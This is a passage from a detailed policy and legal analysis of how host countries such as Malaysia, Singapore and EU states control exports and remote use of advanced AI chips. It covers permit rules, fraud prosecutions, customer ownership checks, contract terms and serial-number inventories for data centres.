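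The main thresholds match the American ones described in Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS further restricts exports of artificial intelligence and advanced chips to China* (2025). A chip is covered if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so a manufacturer can't avoid the control by making a smaller chip with the same design. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the first threshold. The directive also covers a range of weaker data-centre chips, as well as computers that contain any of these chips. It sets no minimum quantity, so it applies even to a single server.

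MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* sets out the procedure, which runs as follows when combined with the directive:

1. The exporter compares the chip with the thresholds, using the manufacturer's specifications and the US classification number.
2. At least 30 days before the shipment, it emails an assessment form to the Strategic Trade Secretariat, the office in MITI that handles export permits.
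3. The secretariat replies by email, stating whether the shipment needs a permit.
4. If it does, the exporter applies for one and attaches the manufacturer's classification and a re-export licence from the country of origin.

On the form, the exporter gives the chips' model, manufacturer, origin and number, and the end user's name, address and country. The exporter also states whether the end user is a military body or under sanctions, what the chips are for, and the shipment's ports, dates, carrier and final destination.

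The form has no field for serial numbers, so an inspector who later finds eight servers in a warehouse can't tell from the form whether they are the eight that received a permit. It also has no field for the end user's ultimate parent. An exporter sending chips to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could truthfully enter "Singapore" as the end user's country, although US law treats that delivery much like one to China. The secretariat could add both fields without changing any law.

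The rules also apply in Malaysia's free zones, where companies can hold goods or switch carriers without paying duty. Companies with an internal compliance programme can apply for a permit covering several shipments. MITI tells exporters to look for warning signs before they file, such as a large order from a new or unknown company, a shell company as buyer, or an order for more chips than a data centre has a clear use for.

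A person who knowingly fails to give notice when the Act requires it faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. The maximums are halved for offences without intent or knowledge. RM20 million is about $5 million, less than the price of two of the 32 racks that Indosat ordered for Jakarta. The fine alone is therefore a weak deterrent to a large smuggling business, and the threat of prison probably matters more to the managers who sign the forms.

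### Who has to give notice?

MITI has published three versions of this duty. The directive requires exporters to give notice if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips are for a "restricted activity", meaning work on weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems. The guideline tells exporters to send the form for any chip that meets or might meet the specification, and its instructions don't limit this to weapons. MITI's announcement on the day of the directive, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), states that all exports, transhipments and transits of such chips need a permit.

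If the Shenzhen buyer of the servers runs an online shop and has no link to weapons, the directive's wording doesn't seem to require notice. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), an analysis by a Malaysian law firm, gives the same reading of the directive and section 12, but leaves open whether MITI will insist on notice in every case. A defendant could argue strongly that a press statement can't create a criminal offence. However, the definition of a restricted activity includes dealing with anyone engaged in weapons work, so selling to a Chinese buyer that also supplies a missile programme would count even if the buyer wanted the chips for something else.

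An honest exporter should send the form every time, since it takes an email and a month's wait. The ambiguity is more serious for MITI, because the most likely form of diversion is the sale of chips to a commercial Chinese buyer. The ministry could remove the doubt by adding AI chips to the Strategic Items List, since goods on that list need a permit whatever their purpose. In July 2025 it said the directive was meant to close gaps while it reviewed that step. The version of the list on its page *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* includes amendments only up to 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive. DNH, another law firm, mentions amendments to the Act proposed for 2026. The World Trade Organization's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) records Malaysia's notification in July 2026 that it still controlled AI chips as "unlisted" goods.

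MITI's announcement also refers only to chips "of US origin", but the directive has no such limit. Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so a customs officer might well record Taiwan as their origin. The directive's broader wording avoids disputes over whether a US-designed chip made in Taiwan is of US origin.

### What Malaysia told data centres in November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before the remote-access rule took effect, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data-centre operators in Malaysia should comply with the new US restrictions. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the ministry would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the requirements from Washington. Malaysia was still asking US officials to explain the licensing and how the rules applied to services for third parties, according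 to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysia has since told the same projects not to deal with companies blacklisted by the US.

The minister's statement did not change Malaysian law. An operator that ignored it would risk its supply of chips and its relations with the ministry, but would not break Malaysian law by that alone. Six days earlier, when asked about the tenant Speedmatrix, Johari had said that if a company bought chips for its own use in data centres, "I cannot see what law" would apply. At the same event he described a possible new law to monitor data centres and their use of AI chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) says the government wants applicants for new sites to disclose who will run them, where they are and how many graphics processing units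 (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they will bring in.

Officials are also reviewing earlier shipments with help from customs and enforcement agencies, according to Alhadjri and Zain (2026) in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. Johari said on 18 November that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules and would need the shipping manifests before it could act.

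On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia had asked the US for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), the list would allow the government to track shipments in a public registry. A list of names would give officials only a starting point. If they also had quantities and serial numbers, they could compare the chips that arrived with those that customs saw leave and those still in the data halls.

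Suppliers' licence applications and reports should soon give BIS much of this information for new deliveries, but it will have less on the chips that arrived before November. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential unless the government decides that disclosure is in the national interest, so BIS may be more willing to share names with a closed government register than with a public one.

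### Singapore: strategic goods and false statements

Singapore has an older and broader system. Importers and exporters need a customs permit for most commercial shipments, but the permit mainly declares what the goods are, their value and who is trading them. Some goods need closer control. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025), a circular to traders, explains that these goods fall under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Regulations, which both follow the main multilateral export-control regimes (groups of countries that agree on common lists of sensitive goods).

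Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers the export and transhipment of listed goods, some transit and brokering, and the electronic transfer of controlled technology. It also covers unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects that they are for weapons of mass destruction. On a first conviction, a court can fine the offender up to three times the value of the goods, whereas Malaysia's maximum fine does not rise with the value of the shipment.

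The US set its thresholds for AI chips on its own, outside the multilateral lists, so a chip that meets them isn't automatically a strategic good in Singapore. A server may still be on Singapore's list for another reason, such as its encryption or its speed at scientific calculations, so an exporter should ask the manufacturer for a Singapore classification as well as a US one.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it expects companies to take them into account and does not accept the use of fraud or dishonesty to get around them, according to its Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*.

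The investigation behind the server-fraud prosecutions started with an anonymous tip, not a request from the US. Prosecutors have relied on the law against fraud by false representation, and allege that the defendants deceived the suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus. According to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), three managers of the Aperia Group, a Singapore technology business, allegedly told these suppliers between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user. A Chinese national is accused of telling Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them out.

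The case has grown considerably since the first three arrests.

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Prosecutors charge three men with fraud |
| April 2026 | They charge Aperia's chief financial officer |
| July 2026 | They charge four companies and add money-laundering and other charges; police block the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seize about S$1 million |
| 13 November 2026 | They charge a fifth person, a director of the company Superphi, with 41 offences |

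The charges against the Superphi director concern 917 servers that two companies bought from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police say he had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. He could go to prison for up to 10 years on each charge and be fined up to S$500,000. If each server held eight AI chips, a common design, together they would hold more than 7,300. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that five people and six companies have been charged in total.

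No verdict has been reported on any of these allegations. On 1 July the first four defendants had not entered pleas and were about to attend a pre-trial conference, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report.

Fraud law is useful to a host country because prosecutors need to prove only that someone lied to a supplier, not that anyone broke a US rule or that the chips reached China. They can also pursue the money, which a customs penalty might leave untouched. But fraud law applies only to buyers who lie. If a Singapore company had told Dell truthfully that it would rent the servers to a Chinese developer, and Dell had sold them anyway, there would have been no false statement to prosecute.

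A fraud case also depends on the supplier's records of what the buyer told it. In 2025 Singapore asked for information about Super Micro, an American company, but has received little help. According to Koh's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (2026), police found insufficient evidence on some suspected false declarations partly because they had limited information. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that Singapore and the US have since agreed to keep communicating about the investigations.

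### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand's main trade-control law is a 2019 act on goods related to weapons of mass destruction. It covers export, reexport, transit, transhipment and brokering, and lets officials control listed dual-use goods and stop unlisted ones they suspect are for weapons. Like Malaysia's directive, it is a poor fit for an ordinary commercial sale of AI servers to a Chinese company. In May 2026 US authorities publicly accused a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI programme of helping to divert servers worth billions of dollars to Chinese companies. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* describes Thailand as more exposed than Malaysia, which had introduced its permit almost a year before the accusation.

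Indonesia has no single strategic-trade law comparable to Malaysia's. Its controls are spread over customs and trade law and separate acts on nuclear and chemical materials, so an official would probably need a false customs declaration as grounds to stop AI chips from leaving. Batam, where DayOne has a site, is a free-trade zone, and goods leaving it for the rest of Indonesia pass through customs. This gives Indonesia a chance to record a server moving from Batam to Jakarta. Malaysia has no similar chance when a server moves from Johor to Kuala Lumpur.

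Brazil has controlled exports of "sensitive goods" and directly related services since 1995. Its control lists cover nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology, and the law was not written with commercial AI servers in mind. Brazil has not joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, the multilateral regime that covers general computing equipment. An operator in any of these three countries should get written advice from the licensing authority before sending AI chips abroad, because new national rules could quickly follow the US measures.

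### The European Union

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, applies directly in every member state, so it governs servers leaving Finland. A company needs an authorisation from its national authority to export anything listed in Annex I. The EU (2025) extended the annex after all its members had committed to control more items, and the additions include some advanced computing circuits. The European and American lists still differ, so an exporter has to check each server model against the EU's wording.

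An exporter needs an authorisation for unlisted goods if it knows, or the authorities have told it, that they are for weapons of mass destruction. The same applies to certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo. It is doubtful whether China counts as such a country, because the EU's arms restrictions on it rest on a political declaration from 1989. A member state can also impose its own controls on unlisted goods for reasons of public security, so Finland could introduce its own permit for AI chips.

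Listed goods generally move freely within the EU, except for a short list of the most sensitive. A tenant can send servers from Finland to another member state without an authorisation. Exporting listed servers from there to a country outside the EU still requires one, and this must be stated on the invoice for the transfer within the EU, but the servers may not pass through Finnish customs again.

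### Why a host can't simply enforce a US rule

Officials can search a building, seize a server or prosecute a company only if their own country's law allows it. US export rules are not part of Malaysian or Singaporean law, and neither country has a general duty under international law to apply them. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, does require every country to control goods related to weapons of mass destruction, which is why so many of these export laws depend on a weapons link. BIS can cut a Malaysian company off from US goods, but it can't send inspectors into a Johor data centre without Malaysia's consent.

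Malaysia's permit avoids part of this problem by requiring exporters to attach the foreign licence. If BIS refuses to let the servers go to Shenzhen, the exporter has nothing to attach, and MITI can refuse the permit under Malaysian law without judging whether the US was right. The guideline's checklist lists the US licence as "if applicable", so an exporter that needs none should attach an explanation. Relying on US decisions is efficient for a ministry with few chip specialists, but it means Malaysian practice will become stricter or looser whenever US policy does.

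Sovereignty is one objection to such arrangements. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the US, but would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing. Malaysia can hold both positions as long as the US asks only for control of the chips, but they would conflict if the US supplied chips only on condition that Chinese owners were excluded.

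A government can also forbid companies from obeying a foreign rule. The EU does this for certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but not for the chip controls.

Fulcrum argues that many governments in the region lack the capacity to trace owners and monitor use, rather than the political will. That is probably true for the most complicated ownership chains. But Malaysia's trade minister said he could not identify a law under which to investigate, a simpler problem that more trained inspectors would not solve.

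### Imports, local sales and remote use

A permit like Malaysia's doesn't cover AI chips that stay in the country after import, so a company can import chips, use them for a forbidden customer and scrap them in the same building. If nobody recorded the chips when they arrived, officials may not notice an illegal export for years.

Malaysia may not need a new act of parliament to fix the first part of this, because its Customs Act already lets the finance minister require a licence for imports. An order covering AI chips could require each importer to give the model, serial numbers, owner and intended site. This would create the register Johari wants and cover every future delivery, but chips already in the country would need a separate declaration. If some importers received tax exemptions that name a site and list the equipment, the tax authorities could supply part of the record.

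Sales inside the country should be reported rather than subject to prior approval, because requiring permission for every sale would burden many harmless deals. If the owner had to notify the ministry within a week of selling or moving a server, the ministry could still track the chips. The notice should name both the buyer and its ultimate parent. Otherwise, a Chinese company could take ownership of the chips through a local subsidiary, and the register would show only a sale between two Malaysian companies.

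Remote use is the largest gap. An export permit can't cover it, because no goods leave Malaysia, and Malaysian rules don't require data centres to disclose their end users. Teoh reports industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. That figure includes ordinary servers, so it overstates the use of AI chips.

The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?*, written before Malaysia introduced the permit, proposed extending the Strategic Trade Act to rented computing or passing a separate law. Providers would have to verify their clients, record where training data came from and report sensitive uses. Verifying clients is practical because providers already sign contracts with them and invoice them. Recording the origin of data is much less practical, because a customer that rents whole servers may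 encrypt its files, and the provider would have to rely on the customer's description of their contents.

The table shows how each place treats AI chips under its own law. US requirements apply in addition.

| Place | Import | Sale or move inside | Export | Transit and transhipment | Remote use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Customs declaration | No chip permit | Permit, but unclear for sales with no weapons link | Same as export | No control |
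| Singapore | Customs permit, which works as a declaration | No chip permit; fraud law if a buyer lies | Permit for listed goods or suspected weapons use | Permit for transhipment and some transit of listed goods | No control on ordinary rental |
| Thailand | Customs declaration | No known chip rule | Controls on listed goods and suspected weapons use | Same law as export | No known chip rule |
| Indonesia | Customs declaration | Customs check on goods leaving Batam | No general strategic-trade law | No known chip rule | No known chip rule |
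| Brazil | Customs declaration | No known chip rule | Controls on weapons-related goods only | No known chip rule | No known chip rule |
| EU | Customs declaration | Mostly free, even between member states | Authorisation for listed goods, suspected weapons use and some military uses | Authorities can stop listed goods that may be for weapons | No control on ordinary rental |

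## Finding out who uses the computing power

None of these host countries controls the ordinary rental of AI chips over a network, so for now the companies that supply the computing power have to find out who uses it. BIS now requires data centres to investigate their customers. Because the remote-access rule also covers indirect supply, identifying the company that pays the bill isn't enough.

### What each company can see

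| Company | What it can see for itself | What it must ask the next company |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Power use in each hall, deliveries, visitors, network lines entering the building | Who owns the servers, who uses them, and how many AI chips each user has |
| Tenant | Server models, serial numbers, its own contracts | Who the compute provider's customers are |
| Compute provider | Customer accounts, payments, chips reserved, hours used | Who the work is for, and who that company's ultimate parent is |
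| End user | Its own programs and data | Nobody: it declares its parent and purpose |

The questions go down this chain before the servers start work, and the answers come back up:

1. The operator asks the tenant for a list of every company that will own, lease or use servers in its hall.
2. The tenant asks each compute provider it supplies for the same list, and the provider asks each of its customers.
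3. Each customer states whether the work is its own. If it is working for another company, the provider puts the questions to that company too, and carries on until it reaches the end user.
4. The provider checks the answers against documents.
5. Each company reports its chip totals upwards, and the operator compares them with what is in the hall. If the hall holds 8,000 AI chips and the lists account for 7,000, the tenant has to explain the other 1,000.

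The compute provider has the most work to do, because it is usually the only company that deals with the end user directly.

### Checking identity and ownership

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises exporters and resellers to check the corporate structure and headquarters of both customers and end users. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) adds a check on "ultimate beneficial ownership", meaning the people who ultimately own or control a company. Exporters and resellers need both checks because knowing who owns or controls a company helps to show where it is really run.

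BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) says suppliers should ask for customers' names, addresses, parent companies and lines of business, and whether they will use the chips themselves, keep them in stock, resell them or sell computing on them. BIS suggests asking new customers for a copy of their business licence and checking whether they were founded after October 2022, when the chip controls began. It also recommends looking for mismatches, such as a phone number from the wrong country.

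The supplier should confirm the answers with documents that the customer didn't write. An extract from the company register names the shareholders. If one of them is a company, the supplier needs that company's extract too, and so on up to a company with no parent. Audited accounts often name the parent. Bank records show who pays the invoices, and a payment from a company that isn't in the file needs an explanation.

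### A chain of four companies

Suppose an operator has a 40-megawatt data centre in Johor, and the AI chips in it are all H100s. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, as at DayOne's campus, the chain looks like this:

| Company | Headquarters | Shareholders | Part of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Singapore | Four investment funds, 25% each | 40 MW |
| Tenant | Kuala Lumpur | A Malaysian family company, 100% | 12 MW, 8,000 chips |
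| Compute provider | Singapore | A Japanese group, 80%; staff, 20% | 6 MW, 4,000 chips |
| End user | Kuala Lumpur | A Singapore holding company, 60%; three local directors, 40% | 3 MW, 2,000 chips |

A developer in Hangzhou owns 60 per cent of the Singapore holding company.

If the operator checks only its direct customer, it finds a Malaysian company with a Malaysian owner and records 12 megawatts of Malaysian use. The tenant checks its own customer and finds a Japanese-owned business. Both findings are correct, but neither company learns of the developer. The compute provider can also miss the developer if it checks only the end user's register, which lists a Singapore company and three Malaysians. The developer is named one level higher, in the holding company's register.

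Ownership percentages can also mislead, so the checker should establish who has control at each level before multiplying them. The developer owns 60 per cent of the holding company, which owns 60 per cent of the end user. The developer therefore controls both companies and is the ultimate parent, even though multiplying the stakes gives it 36 per cent of the end user, which looks like a minority stake.

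The end user's 2,000 chips total about 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the remote-access threshold. They use 7.5 per cent of the building's power, so the operator would be unlikely to notice them from their power use. Unless an exemption applies, somebody in the chain needs a licence, but three of the four companies could have accurate records that show no Chinese customer.

The example resembles the Wall Street Journal's account of the developer that rented servers through a Kuala Lumpur company with three Malaysian directors. Other users may hide behind more intermediaries, and a checker who relies on the intermediaries' answers may never find them.

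Other Chinese users rent computing power openly. The Chinese technology company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. In such a case the provider knows who its customer is and only has to work out whether it needs a licence.

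### BIS's eleven warning signs

BIS wrote the May 2025 guidance mainly for companies that sell AI chips, but operators and compute providers can use the same warning signs. The right-hand column lists evidence that could show whether each sign points to a real problem.

| Warning sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| The customer received no AI chips before October 2022 | Business plan, funding, signed customers |
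| It received some before then, but far more since | Contracts that explain the growth |
| It gives a home address, no other place of use, and orders too many chips for personal use | Lease for the site where the chips will run |
| It has little or no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from other versions | Business licence, accounts, a translation of the site |
| The installation address is unknown, or the headquarters or ultimate parent is unclear | Registers for every company up to the top |
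| The recipient's business doesn't normally need many AI chips, as with a freight forwarder | The company it is acting for |
| Its address matches or resembles that of a company on a US restriction list | Leases and director lists for both |
| The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | The place where its engineers work |
| The buyer's address is in a country where AI chips need a licence | The licence |
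| The data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers | Electricity contract, a site visit |
| A compute provider can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Customer list with headquarters and parents |

Some of these signs are stronger than others. The first two fit a large share of honest AI companies, because demand for these chips grew enormously after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An unclear parent company is far more serious, as is a compute provider that can't say who its users are. A data centre without enough power for the servers it has ordered is also a strong sign, because the chips may be going somewhere else.

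A company that sees a warning sign must ask more questions, and may go ahead if the answers are satisfactory. BIS forbids exporters to "self-blind" by not asking, and treats a customer's refusal to sign a statement as a possible warning sign.

A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* notes that BIS's May 2025 documents specifically mention non-US compute providers, while earlier guidance referred only to American ones. BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List, even one that had broken no rule, for training models for Chinese companies if those models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A Malaysian provider therefore has a reason to investigate a customer it has doubts about, even if its lawyers think the contract is legal.

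Two parts of the BIS guidance need updating. One is the recommendation to give extra scrutiny to data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers. That much power would run about 6,700 H100s, nearly nine times the remote-access threshold of November 2026. A company that checked only sites of that size would miss many that now need a licence.

BIS suggested a statement in which compute providers declare that they give no access to AI chips for *training* models on behalf of parties *headquartered* in China or the other D:5 countries. A provider could truthfully sign it while a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary used 2,000 H100s to run a finished model. The remote-access rule covers that use, so a new statement should cover running models as well as training them, and parties whose ultimate parent is headquartered in those countries as well as parties headquartered there themselves.

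### Contract terms

The operator in the example has a contract with the tenant but none with the compute provider or the end user, so it can't demand answers from either. Its lease has to make the tenant put the same duties into the next contract, and so on down the chain. BIS recommends this too. The main terms could be:

- Users: the customer names each user, its headquarters and its ultimate parent before work starts, and reports any change within seven days.
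- Resale: the customer may not resell computing without written consent, and any approved reseller accepts the same terms.
- Limits: computing for companies with Chinese parents stays below the threshold unless there is a licence, and the contract states who applies for one.
- Audit: an independent auditor may read customer files and usage totals once a year, and at any time after a warning sign.
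- Suspension: the provider may close an account if the customer leaves a question unanswered for ten working days, and the customer keeps paying.
- Termination: a false answer or an undeclared user ends the contract.

The suspension clause matters because proof of a US export violation may take years to obtain, and an operator that must prove one before acting will fear a claim for damages. The clause instead lets the operator act on a missed deadline, which is easy to prove.

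It also matters who can suspend the service. The operator could cut power to the tenant's hall, but that would shut down 12 megawatts of computing to stop a customer using 3 megawatts. The compute provider can close a single account. The lease should therefore let the operator require the tenant to have the account closed, and allow a power cut only if nobody in the chain cooperates.

The law firm Morgan Lewis warns that customers in China may be unable to accept a clause stating that US export controls apply to them. A possible substitute is for each side to promise the other accurate information needed to comply with laws that might apply, without endorsing any country's law. The firm concedes that this makes the contract less certain. An operator can recover some certainty with a right to suspend service if the customer fails to provide the information, because a court would then not have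 to decide whether US law applied.

The same firm says that standard clauses and signed statements don't protect a company that ignores other evidence. For example, if a customer signs a statement that it has no Chinese users but its engineers all log in from Hangzhou, the provider should expect BIS to ask about the logins.

Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's computing capacity for five to seven years, and many of those agreements probably lack terms like these. The best time to add them is when a customer asks for more space or newer chips. Operators also need to repeat the ownership check at least once a year and after any sale of shares, because a buyer in Shenzhen could acquire a Japanese-owned end user in the third year of a contract.

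### What to keep on file

For each user, the file should hold the answers, the supporting documents, the result of screening against US lists, and a dated note of who approved the customer and why. The dates matter because, as Morrison Foerster explain, the remote-access requirement depends on what a party knew at the time of the transaction. A note written at that time, explaining why the provider dismissed a warning sign, is good evidence of what the provider believed, and is worth much more than one written after BIS has contacted the provider.

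Each month, the provider should also record the largest number of AI chips each customer used at one time. Total hours would not be enough, because the threshold measures computing power, and a customer that used 2,000 chips for a week could look small in a yearly total.

US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years. BIS amended the record-keeping rules in November 2026, so a lawyer should check the current text. Keeping files for the length of the contract plus five years is a cautious choice.

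In October 2024 BIS opened a programme under which approved foreign data centres could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give detailed information about their customers. An operator that keeps good customer records could answer such a request in days.

### Testing a claim that servers only make recommendations

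Commercial recommender systems are exempt from the remote-access requirement, so a company that runs a shopping or video app has an incentive to say that all its servers run recommenders. Tan suggests that governments could separate ordinary uses from AI training by restricting only the most powerful processors, which streaming and storage don't need. This works less well for recommenders, because the largest ones also run on AI chips.

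Suppose a video company rents 3,000 H100s, which together draw about 4.5 megawatts at full load, and claims the exemption for all of them. Three kinds of record can help test the claim.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Operator | How hard the servers are working, hour by hour | Which program is running |
| Network | Whoever supplies the connection | Amount and timing of traffic, addresses at the other end | The content of encrypted traffic, or who is really behind an address |
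| Usage | Compute provider, or the customer if it rents whole servers | Chips per job, length of each job, which account ran it | What a job does, if the customer has labelled it falsely |

The provider should first get a precise, testable claim from the company. The company should name the app and the countries it serves, and state how many requests the app receives per hour, how many chips answer them, and how many train the recommender.

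The provider can then compare the request figures with the power records. If the app has three times as many users at nine in the evening as at four in the morning, servers that only answer requests should draw noticeably less power before dawn. If they draw 4.3 megawatts day and night for three weeks, they are doing something else as well. That may be innocent, because companies often retrain recommenders and may do so in quiet hours. A daily rise and fall doesn't prove the claim either, since a chatbot also gets fewer requests at night.

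An auditor can get better evidence from a small experiment. The auditor picks a row of servers at random and asks the company to send that row's requests elsewhere for an hour. If the row only answers requests, its power use should drop to an idle level. If power use stays high, the auditor asks to see what is running. Each test covers only one row for one hour, so the auditor has to repeat it with little warning.

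To tell whether servers are training a recommender or a language model, the auditor needs to read the job records and look at samples of the input. A recommender typically learns from logs of what people watched, clicked or bought, and stores large tables describing users and products. A language model learns mostly from text, and a large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Some newer recommenders use the same basic design as language models, which makes the two harder to tell apart, so the auditor should be an engineer who has built such systems.

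The test depends on the customer's cooperation, which is reasonable to demand from a company claiming an exemption. If the customer refuses, the provider can count all 3,000 chips towards the threshold and apply for a licence. The customer can make the test easier by running its recommender on servers that do no other work.

### Can an operator that rents out space know what runs there?

Operators object that they can't know who uses the computing power because they don't own the servers or have passwords to them. The traffic through their buildings is encrypted, and tenants wouldn't let them open a machine. They might add that a warehouse owner isn't expected to read the letters a tenant stores there.

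Nothing an operator normally records would distinguish a language model for a bank from one for a Chinese army laboratory. The law firm Morgan Lewis sympathises with operators, writing that data centres "are not the police, nor are they even financial institutions", and that many of their judgments about risk will be wrong.

The remote-access requirement mostly depends on who the user is and how much computing it gets. An operator can set conditions on both in the lease, and it can see whether a tenant that declared 2 megawatts of AI servers is drawing 6. US export rules define knowledge broadly, so an operator that noticed the difference and said nothing would struggle to claim it didn't know.

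An operator may still be unable to discover the truth from its own records if the tenant, the compute provider and the end user all give it the same false answer. A fair regulator would judge the operator on whether it asked, whether it compared the answers with what it could see, and what it did about any mismatch. Morgan Lewis recommend a written "high probability" protocol, a fixed set of criteria for deciding when a suspicion is strong enough to act on. Such a protocol would also make it harder for managers to treat their largest tenant more leniently.

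### Privacy and trade secrets

According to Tan, cloud providers have the technical ability to monitor what their users run but generally say they don't, partly to protect customers' privacy. Customers have good reasons to want that privacy, since a hospital's servers hold patient records and an AI company's job records could reveal how it trains its models.

Some will also worry about who can see the information. Tan notes that Chinese use of American clouds may help US agencies follow Chinese AI developers, because US surveillance law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. A Malaysian bank with no Chinese connection might reasonably object to sending its usage records to an American supplier.

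Most of the checks don't require anyone to look at a customer's data. They rely on names, parent companies and chip counts, which a provider largely needs anyway to send an invoice. Only the recommender test requires someone to examine the customer's work itself, and only when the customer asks for the exemption.

Commercial secrecy is harder to handle, because a compute provider won't want to show its customer list to a tenant that may also sell computing. An independent auditor can read the list and report only whether it is complete and how many chips are used by companies with Chinese parents. The operator or the host government should choose the auditor, since one chosen by the provider would risk losing the work by reporting bad news. The auditor could keep the detailed records in the host country and release them only under that country's law.

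The checks can also be lighter for small customers. Tan proposes strict checks for companies linked to the Entity List and an audit when a renter passes a set amount of computing power. The legal threshold would be too high for this purpose, because several related customers could each stay below it. A provider might instead ask every customer to name its parent company and begin full checks at about 150 H100s, a fifth of the threshold. A university department renting eight chips would then fill in one short form.

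## Checking that the chips are still there

A customer file records who is supposed to use the chips but not whether the chips are still in the building, so someone has to check that separately. The main methods differ widely in what they can find.

| Check | Who can make it | What it can find | Cost and intrusion | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory by serial number | Owner, operator, lender, auditor | Missing, swapped or undeclared chips | Low cost; someone enters the halls | Contract |
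| Visit by host officials | Customs, trade ministry, licensing authority | The same, plus false paperwork | Staff time; intrusive if unannounced | Host law or permit conditions |
| BIS end-use check | US officers | Whether a particular shipment is where its papers say | Little cost to the operator; politically sensitive | US export rules, with the host's consent |
| Validated end-user programme | The data centre reports, BIS reviews | Weak security, unexplained changes in stock | Costly to prepare; US officials see customer details | Voluntary agreement with BIS |
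| Satellite and power estimates | Anyone, for images; operator or utility, for power | Very large gaps between declared and real capacity | Low cost; nobody enters | None needed for images; contract or host law for meter data |
| Location reporting by the chip | Chip designer, supplier or owner | A chip that answers from the wrong place or stops answering | Low cost per chip; runs continuously | The owner's consent, or US law if Congress passes the Chip Security Act |

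### Counting by serial number

An inventory compares the serial numbers of the AI chips and servers in the halls with the supplier's list of what it shipped, after allowing for chips that left for legitimate reasons. If a tenant has received 10,000 chips, sent back 120 for repair, received 100 replacements and moved 60 to another site, the halls and the spare-parts store should together hold 9,920. The tenant needs a document listing the serial numbers for each repair and move, because otherwise an inspector can't tell whether a missing chip was sent for repair or sold.

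To find missing chips, inspectors should pick serial numbers from the supplier's list and ask to see those chips. Picking chips in the hall and looking them up on the list can reveal undeclared equipment, but not missing chips. Both checks are worth doing. Inspectors rarely need to open a server, since its management software normally reports the serial numbers of the chips inside, but they should open a few to check that the numbers match.

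Owners have their own reasons to track goods that stay in the country. Exyte Management received a $1.5 million penalty for failing to prevent in-country transfers to companies on the Entity List, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), testimony by the head of enforcement at BIS.

### How many chips to check

A random sample can replace a full count if the inspector mainly wants to know whether a substantial number of chips has gone. Suppose 200 of 10,000 chips are missing, or 2 per cent, and the inspector picks 150 serial numbers at random. The chance that the first chip is present is 9,800 in 10,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 9,799 in 9,999, and so on. The chance that all 150 are present is therefore:

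(9,800 ÷ 10,000) × (9,799 ÷ 9,999) × … × (9,651 ÷ 9,851) ≈ 0.05

The sample has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. Raising 0.98 to the power of 150 and subtracting the result from 1 gives nearly the same answer and is easier on a calculator. The chance of finding a gap falls quickly as the share of missing chips gets smaller.

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 150 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
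|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 95% | About 150 |
| 100 (1%) | 78% | About 290 |
| 50 (0.5%) | 53% | About 580 |
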